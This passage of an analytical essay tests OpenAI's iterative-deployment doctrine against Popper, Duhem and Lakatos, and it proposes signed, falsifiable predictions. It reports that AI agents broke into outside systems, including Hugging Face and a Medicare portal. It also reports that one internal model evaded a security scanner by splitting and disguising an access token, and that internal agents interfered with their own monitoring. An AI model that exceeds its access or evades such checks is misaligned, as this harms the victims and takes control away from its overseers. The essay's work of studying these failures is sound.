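| OpenAI | Medicare portal, June | 97 days |
| Anthropic | Three organisations, from April | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |

Release strategy does not explain these accidents well. On Anthropic's side, the models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, which outsiders could use, the more restricted Mythos 5, and a model that existed only inside the company. OpenAI's Hugging Face intrusion involved an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale that week. Neither company had learned from wide release how to keep its agents contained, and holding a model back hadn't prevented the problem because the agents did the damage before release or apart from it.

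If OpenAI's spokesperson was right that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, the pattern extends to Google and Meta. Meta would be the most informative company to add to the comparison because it has released so many models for download, and outside developers may have encountered the behaviour before Meta did. However, the spokesperson was defending OpenAI against a lawsuit and so had good reason to describe the problem as industry-wide.

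Disclosure times are a poor substitute for detection times. In the Medicare case, 42 of the 97 days before disclosure came after OpenAI had recognised what its agent had done. Those 42 days reflect how long OpenAI and the Australian government took to tell people, not how well OpenAI was monitoring its agents. A company that found an intrusion on the first day and disclosed it after 97 days would have the same disclosure time.

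The three disclosures may not be independent. Anthropic's came nine days after the public learned of OpenAI's role at Hugging Face. If the Hugging Face incident led Anthropic to search its own records, as it led OpenAI to search for the Medicare case, then Anthropic's disclosure time depends partly on when OpenAI's role was discovered.

### Other explanations for any difference

Even a large difference between developers could be luck, because there are so few of them, whereas John Snow's cholera study compared thousands of houses. Suppose observers rank six developers by how fast they detect severe failures, and three of the six release gradually. If release strategy had no effect, there would be 20 equally likely ways to place the three gradual developers in the ranking, and one of these puts them in the top three places. The best possible result for the doctrine would therefore occur by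 chance one time in 20.

Detection time also depends on usage, so a developer with fewer users can look slower even if it is just as good at noticing failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million uses and people recognise one occurrence in a hundred, a developer with 100 million uses a day will typically recognise it after about 10 days, and a developer with a million uses a day after about 1,000. Counting occurrences before recognition would be fairer than counting days, but companies rarely publish usage figures in enough detail to do this.

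Differences in disclosure can make the safer developer look worse. If one company has 100 serious failures and reports 60, while another has 200 and reports 20, the safer company has three times as many on its public record. Anthropic published a detailed account of the faults in Mythos Preview, a model it wasn't selling to the public. Someone who compared developers by counting published faults would rate Anthropic worse for publishing that account.

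Developers also choose their release strategies for reasons related to the outcome. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI restricted their strongest models in 2026 because those models were unusually good at hacking. If restricted models have more dangerous failures, the restriction may not be the cause, because the models were riskier to begin with. Anthropic noted that its scaling policy had not required it to restrict Mythos, so outsiders cannot use the policy to find two similar models where only one crossed a fixed threshold for restriction.

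### When a cautious developer learns from its rivals

In Snow's cholera study, one household's clean water did little to protect a neighbour who drank the dirty supply. AI developers, by contrast, constantly learn from each other. They read each other's reports on misuse, hire each other's staff and watch what happens to each other's customers. A developer that waits can therefore learn many of the lessons of a release without releasing anything.

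Suppose OpenAI's releases reduce its own serious failures by 40%, and a rival that has released nothing reduces its failures by 30% by studying OpenAI's experience. If the two companies started at the same level, comparing them would suggest that release reduces failures by only about 10 percentage points, because the comparison leaves out the 30-point reduction that both companies got from OpenAI's releases.

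OpenAI's WildChat forecasts suggest that learning from the public's use of another developer's model works better for ordinary chat failures than for agent failures. Anthropic probably benefited from such learning when it initially delayed Claude, because it could watch the public use ChatGPT before deploying Claude widely.

If every developer waited for someone else to release first, none would have a rival's experience to learn from. This is the doctrine's best defence against the claim that cautious developers do just as well. But developers' ability to learn from each other also weakens the case for any particular company's releases, since one developer could supply much of what the others need to know.

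Rivals can also harm each other. One company's release may push a cautious rival to hurry, cut its testing short and have more failures. A comparison would then make the company that released first look better than it deserves, because its release made the rival's record worse. Anthropic tied its decision to deploy Claude to the state of public competition, so its release date depended partly on what OpenAI and others had done. Observers cannot tell in which direction the comparison is wrong without knowing how strong each effect is.

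### Comparing a developer with its own past

A better design is to follow one developer before and after it changes strategy, and to compare it with another that did not change over the same period. Economists call this *difference-in-differences*:

effect of the change = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

A is the developer that changed, B is the one that didn't, and each term is the average result per model. Suppose A adds a six-week restricted stage to its releases, and the number of severe failures first discovered after general release falls from 20 per model to 12. Over the same period, B's number falls from 18 to 15, perhaps because testing methods have improved everywhere. The estimated effect is −8 − (−3) = −5, or five fewer severe failures per model. A simple before-and-after comparison for A would have put the effect at eight fewer.

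This design controls for fixed differences between the companies, such as B's smaller public or its habit of reporting less. It still relies on the assumption that A's number would have fallen by three, as B's did, if A had not changed. A new law, a scandal at one company or a sudden rise in its user numbers would break that assumption, and all of these were common in 2026.

Google could serve as A if it keeps the restricted first stage it used for Argon. Finding a B is harder, because OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their strongest models in the same year. xAI might qualify if its strategy stays the same. Another option is to compare Meta's closed models with its downloadable ones, now that it has both, which would hold the company's staff and reporting habits constant. But Meta has said it will be more careful about publishing weights as the risks grow, so its downloadable models may be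 less dangerous from the start.

For each model, observers would need:

- the dates of first internal use, first outside access and general release
- the number of people using it each week, and roughly what they use it for
- for every severe failure, by a definition all developers share, the dates of its first occurrence, its recognition and a fix that reached all affected users
- who found the failure, and whether another company's experience had prompted the search
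- the developer's reason for changing strategy, written down before the results came in
- the model's capability when it came out, so that observers can compare similar models.

Developers already have most of this information in some form, though few would publish the weekly figures or the dates of failures nobody else noticed. The regulators who receive incident reports in California and the EU could collect part of it confidentially and publish only the averages. At OpenAI's recent pace of a major model roughly every eleven weeks, comparing the year before a change with the year after would cover about five models on each side, enough to detect a large effect but not a modest one.

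### Developers are becoming more alike

Agents broke into outside systems during tests at companies that also had widely released models, so experience with public releases has not been enough so far to prevent that kind of accident. The available detection and correction times don't show whether developers who release more gradually detect severe failures sooner or correct them faster, so the likelihood ratio of this evidence is close to 1.

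Changes of strategy are somewhat more informative, because people who began with different views, and who know their own systems better than outsiders do, have moved towards giving access in steps. Sutskever, who had planned to release nothing before superintelligence, came to see more value in gradual release. Zuckerberg became warier of publishing weights. Solaiman's 2023 survey found Google's systems to be among the most often closed. Google later put Argon on sale within two weeks of announcing it, but started with a restricted group, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-6 Astra.

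That is moderate evidence that releasing nothing and publishing everything both look worse to developers than they once did. It is weaker evidence that gradual access is safer, because companies also copy each other, need revenue and respond to governments. Most of them have converged on staged release of their strongest models, but a company can stage each model carefully and still build the next one too soon. As the strategies become more alike, there will also be fewer differences to compare in a natural experiment.

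## Vague terms and assumptions that protect the claim from refutation

OpenAI has never defined how small the steps or how long the waits must be for a release to count as gradual. Google, which gave its strongest model to vetted testers for 13 days before selling it widely, could call its release gradual, and so could a rival that kept the same restriction for a year. Most of the important words in OpenAI's argument have the same problem. The table lists seven of them from OpenAI's statements of 2023 and 2025. The dated versions are illustrative, and OpenAI has not endorsed them.

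| OpenAI's term | A reading that could fail | A reading that could not fail | A version with a number and a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gradual" | No model is far stronger than the one before | The change happens in steps of some size | No OpenAI model of 2027 beats the best earlier model by more than 7 points (half a year's progress) on Epoch's index |
| "tight" | Fixes arrive before the next model | Fixes arrive eventually | In 2027, 80% of fixes for serious failures reach all users within 77 days |
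| "rapid" | OpenAI notices serious failures within weeks | OpenAI learns as fast as it can | OpenAI recognises half of the serious failures of 2027 within 14 days of their first occurrence |
| "relatively low" | No current model could do severe, lasting harm | The stakes are lower than they will be later | No incident involving an OpenAI model does over $100 million of damage before 2028 |
| "increasingly cautious" | Each stronger model gets more testing | OpenAI takes more care in some respect | Each major model of 2027 spends at least three days longer with outside testers than the last |
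| "time to adapt" | Rules and habits change before they are needed | Some time passes between releases | By December 2027, most American firms that use AI have a written policy for staff |
| "best way" | Developers who release in steps have fewer severe failures than those who wait | Anything else would have gone worse | By the end of 2028, assessors find fewer severe failures per model at firms that release every few months than at firms that wait a year |

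OpenAI has not defended the readings that no outcome could refute, but a supporter can fall back on them after a bad result. For example, the stakes in 2023 were lower than they will be when AGI arrives, whatever happens in between. On a stricter reading, the period of low stakes ended for hacking on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity.

"Increasingly cautious" can be true on one measure and false on another, so anyone who chooses the measure afterwards can defend either verdict. OpenAI spent more than six months preparing GPT-4 for release, but has recently released a major model about every 77 days. Work on different models can overlap, so the shorter interval doesn't prove that each one gets less testing. Other measures suggest more caution, since the company has added monitoring, restricted some abilities to vetted customers and withheld a model.

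In 2023 OpenAI came closer to proposing a measure when it wrote that the "ratio of safety progress to capability progress" should increase. But calculating this ratio requires a unit for each, and researchers have no agreed unit of safety progress.

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem showed how a word like "approximately" can make a law trivially true. His example, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, was the chemical law that elements combine in ratios of whole numbers. Measurements are never exact, and some ratio of whole numbers will fit any measurement as closely as anyone likes, so a law that elements combine in *approximately* such ratios would be a truism. "Gradual" has the same defect, because any change is gradual if there is no limit on how large a "small" step can be.

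### Popper on what a theory forbids

The philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in *Science*, recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler easily explained the case without having seen the child, and gave his "thousandfold experience" as the reason for his confidence. Popper replied that Adler would presumably now count this case as part of that experience.

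Popper complained that Adler's theory fitted opposite events equally well. By Adler's account, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, while a man who dies trying to save the child also feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue. Adler's followers saw confirmation everywhere because they could explain any behaviour this way.

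Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, and it would have failed if the photographs had shown no shift. Popper concluded that a good theory rules out certain observations, and that a confirmation counts only if the prediction could have failed. He called it a "soothsayer's trick" to predict things so vaguely that the prediction can hardly fail.

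### A failure that is found, missed or harmful

OpenAI described a suitable test case in its post of 20 July 2026. A long-running internal model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, which works like a password. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and put them back together when its program ran. Such an episode could end in three ways:

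- OpenAI finds the behaviour and pauses the model, as it did. It then concludes that learning from deployment works.
- Nobody notices. The model appears to have a clean record, which OpenAI treats as evidence of safety, and more people get access.
- The model uses the token to take private data, and the victim complains. OpenAI concludes that a safeguard was missing and adds one.

Each response is sensible by itself. The mistake would be to count all three outcomes in favour of the doctrine, which is impossible under the rules of probability. A person's present confidence has to equal the average of the confidence they would have after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is:

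confidence now = P(early find) × confidence after an early find + P(no early find) × confidence otherwise

Suppose a supporter is 60% confident in the doctrine and thinks there is a 70% chance that OpenAI will find a serious failure this year before it does harm. If finding one would raise their confidence to 65%, then not finding one must lower it to about 48%, because 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 48% is about 60%. A supporter who would become more confident whether or not OpenAI finds such a failure has made an error.

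A year without an early find could also mean that there were no serious failures, but outsiders cannot tell unless someone independent has looked.

### Five assumptions that can take the blame

Duhem's better-known point is that a failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong, but not which one. For example, Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied, together with several other assumptions, that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found the opposite. According to Duhem, this did not by itself refute the particle theory, because one of the other assumptions could have been wrong. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient from the symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can examine each wheel separately. Gillies, in *Philosophy of Science in the Twentieth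 Century*, considers this point perhaps Duhem's most important contribution to the subject.

Testing the doctrine also requires *auxiliary assumptions*, further premises that can take the blame when a prediction fails. There are at least five.

1. *Monitoring was adequate.* If OpenAI misses a failure, a supporter can say that better monitoring would have caught it. The company did blame its safeguards after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to IT之家, it said the incident showed that it could not rely on isolated test environments alone. This excuse is now harder to use, because Business Today reports that OpenAI monitors all of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and evaluations.
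2. *The release was really gradual.* The sycophantic GPT-4o update reached ChatGPT's users within two days. A supporter can say that this was not the careful release the doctrine recommends, so its failure doesn't count. The same supporter should then not count quick successes with releases of that kind.
3. *Rivals did not force the pace.* OpenAI wrote in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). If it releases a model too soon, a supporter can blame the competition. But OpenAI expected a race when it adopted the policy, so a policy that works only without rivals would be of little use.
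4. *The failure was of a correctable kind.* When OpenAI cannot undo a harm, a supporter can say that iterative deployment was never meant for such cases. That is fair if OpenAI classified the danger beforehand, as it has done for some severe harms in its Preparedness Framework. It is an excuse if the classification comes after the harm.
5. *Society was given enough time.* If laws arrive late, a supporter can blame legislators. EU lawmakers did postpone their own rules for high-risk AI. But enough time has to mean enough for real legislatures, including slow ones.

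Some of these explanations will sometimes be true. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem's point does not imply that people can always save a hypothesis by adjusting something else. Duhem thought that "good sense" eventually settles such disputes. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot had defended the particle theory of light with repeated corrections, but he gave it up after Foucault's experiment, even though logic did not force him to.

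Duhem warned that nothing clouds good sense more than passions and interests. OpenAI earns money from the releases it judges, which is a good reason to let others judge them. Mowshowitz lists four claims that Apollo Research will assess inside the company: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are much riskier in Popper's sense, meaning more open to refutation, than OpenAI's policy statements.

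One clear case would refute the claim about internal use, and OpenAI may have already reported one. In October it said that agents used internally had been able to interfere with their own monitoring. Whether this refutes the claim depends on what Apollo means by subversion, so Apollo needs to publish its definition before its findings.

### What would have counted against the doctrine in July 2026

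OpenAI said its trouble with the long-running model had reinforced the value of iterative deployment, but it had not said beforehand what results would have weakened the case for it. The table gives four that reasonably could have, including one from the Hugging Face break-in of the same month.

| Outcome that would have counted against the doctrine | What happened |
|---|---|
| The new safeguards miss most of the old misbehaviour in a replay | They caught considerably more of it than before, by OpenAI's account |
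| The restored model gets around the new safeguards within weeks | OpenAI had seen no serious case |
| A severe failure occurs with no milder one before it | Milder ones came first, but staff let the test continue |
| A victim discovers a break-in before OpenAI does | Hugging Face disclosed it three or four days before OpenAI recognised its agents' role |

The first two results favour the doctrine, though only OpenAI could check them. The third is mixed, because the warnings came but did not prevent the harm. The fourth counts against the doctrine, because OpenAI learned of a failure from the organisation its agents had harmed. OpenAI published its favourable conclusion the same day it told Hugging Face what had happened, and the public learned of OpenAI's role only the next day.

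A supporter can reply that the damage was small and that OpenAI had not released the main model involved, but anyone who counts use before release as deployment cannot consistently make the second argument.

### The case for the defence

OpenAI could object that Popper's standard is for scientific theories, while OpenAI is running a policy under uncertainty. A policy needs to be better than the alternatives given what people know now, and they should be able to change it when they learn more. Exact rules can also do damage if the situation changes. A fixed limit on the size of each step might have held back OpenAI's first reasoning models, whose release caused no catastrophe.

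OpenAI also honestly signals its uncertainty with phrases such as "we currently believe", which is appropriate in a field where, as it noted in 2023, most expert predictions had been wrong. These hedges don't prevent refutation. If an agent escaped in 2027, that would refute "we currently believe that no agent will escape in 2027" as clearly as it would refute "no agent will escape in 2027". Vague words like "tight" and "gradual" are what make the claims hard to refute.

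Another defence comes from Imre Lakatos, who thought Popper's test too harsh because all theories face contrary evidence from the start and scientists rarely abandon one for that reason (*Science and Pseudoscience*, 1973). He suggested that some Newtonian physicists would have been as baffled as some Marxists if Popper had asked what would make them give up their theory. He also wanted critics to treat young research programmes leniently, since a programme may take decades to succeed.

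Someone who keeps defending a theory against contrary evidence can be right. *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) describes William Prout's theory that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine's atomic weight at 35.5, which seemed to refute the theory. It eventually prevailed because their purifying methods had not produced a pure element in the sense the theory required. A defender of iterative deployment who blames the monitoring for an apparent refutation could also turn out to be right.

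OpenAI's critics also make a claim that is hard to refute. Someone who expects dangerous failures to stay hidden until it is too late can explain a clean record by saying the failures are still hidden, and a list of repaired faults by saying those were the easy ones to find. Only a catastrophe would settle the matter, and it might leave no survivors to acknowledge the result. If OpenAI has to say what evidence would change its mind, its critics should too.

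The defence answers a demand for rigid rules, but it does not excuse the lack of forecasts. A weather service that gives a 30% chance of rain does not commit itself to any action, yet anyone can check its record after a year. OpenAI could publish forecasts in the same way and keep its policy flexible. OpenAI also deserves less leniency than a young theory in physics, because many of the people exposed to its mistakes never agreed to take part.

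### Which revisions predicted something new

Lakatos expected scientists to protect their theories. In his account, a research programme has a "hard core" that its supporters refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they adjust when results conflict with the theory. He judged the adjustments by whether they led to new predictions that came true. Edmond Halley, using Newton's theory, predicted that a comet would return about 72 years later, and it did. Lakatos wrote that Marxists explained the uprisings in Berlin, Budapest and Prague only after they had happened.

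His 1968 paper makes the distinction more exact. It calls a revision *theoretically progressive* if the new version rules out more than the old one, and *empirically progressive* if some of the new predictions come true. It calls a revision *degenerating* if it removes a conflict only by reinterpreting words.

By this standard, OpenAI's researchers have done better than its policy writers. They made the premise that lessons carry over testable by giving numerical forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave, and they reported that the data did not support a hypothesis they had registered in advance.

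The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 was also progressive. OpenAI defined a level of danger and said what it would do at that level, which ruled out some of its own future conduct. OpenAI acted on that definition in August 2026. Its forecast that it would update the framework before any model reached the Critical level seems to have failed, but the forecast was testable.

The March 2025 revision is harder to judge. In it, OpenAI committed more clearly to the view that lessons from one system make the next one safer, but limited this claim to a world in which capability grows continuously. A sudden jump in capability would now show that the claim did not apply, rather than that it was false.

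Widening the meaning of "deployment" in July 2026 was a degenerating step, because it let an internal failure count as support for the doctrine. But in the same post, OpenAI predicted that such challenges "will not be unique to OpenAI", and ten days later Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations. The prediction came true, though it was not very risky, since many researchers would have expected similar models to behave in similar ways.

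OpenAI's security changes since July respond to a failure it already knew about, but they also add claims that could be proved false. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's environments for training its most advanced models will have no access to the live internet. It also reports that a "Control Room" system can cut off a research run's further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, which an assessor could check by timing the cutoff.

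The limits on superintelligence that OpenAI proposed on 30 November are the latest revision, and they rule out less than any earlier one because they include no figure. According to NDTV Profit, Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

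Downes is right that a limit rules nothing out if it has no value. But OpenAI did name a measure, perplexity, and a condition for passing the first threshold, neither of which was in its 2023 promise to change its plans. If OpenAI published a value for the limit, the proposal would become a progressive revision.

### Five predictions that someone could sign

OpenAI or a critic could change the figures below before signing, but not afterwards. Outside assessors, such as the four organisations that OpenAI admitted in November, would judge the results. If OpenAI withheld data they needed to judge a prediction, that prediction would be decided against OpenAI.

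A signer who is only 80% sure of each prediction should say so. If the five predictions were independent, all of them would come true only about a third of the time, so one miss would not be very surprising.

1. *OpenAI signs: fast containment.* During 2027, whenever an agent in training or testing reaches an outside system without permission, OpenAI will stop it within one hour. In September 2026 an alert took up to 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. With 35 seconds to carry out the stop, staff would have about 41 minutes to decide. Assessors check the full monitoring logs by 31 March 2028. OpenAI loses if a single agent stays connected for longer than an hour.
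2. *OpenAI signs: finding failures first.* OpenAI will recognise at least three quarters of the serious failures that first occur in its released models in 2027 before a victim, journalist or other outsider reports them. A serious failure is one that contributes to serious injury, crime or major financial loss. Assessors combine OpenAI's list with those of regulators and outside investigators, and count on 31 December 2028. OpenAI loses if its share is below 75%. With fewer than ten cases, nobody wins.
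3. *OpenAI signs: lessons that carry over.* For every major model released in 2027, the previous model's safeguards, run unchanged, will stop at least 90% as large a share of forbidden actions as they did on the previous model. Assessors choose the tests before training ends, and OpenAI publishes the result within 30 days of release. It loses if any model falls below 90%.
4. *OpenAI signs: defences that keep up.* Software maintainers will fix at least 90% of the serious security flaws that OpenAI's models find, and that OpenAI reports to them, between January and September 2027. They will do so within 77 days of each report, the recent median interval between its major models. Assessors count on 31 December 2027. OpenAI loses if the share is below 90%, even if the maintainers were the slow ones.
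5. *A critic signs: a severe failure that stays hidden.* At least one failure of an OpenAI model released in 2027 will contribute to ten deaths or $100 million of damage, and OpenAI will not recognise it for at least six months after it first occurs. Assessors with full access to OpenAI's records, and to reports from hospitals, police and insurers, search until 31 December 2029. The critic loses if they find no such case, and may not reply that it is still hidden.
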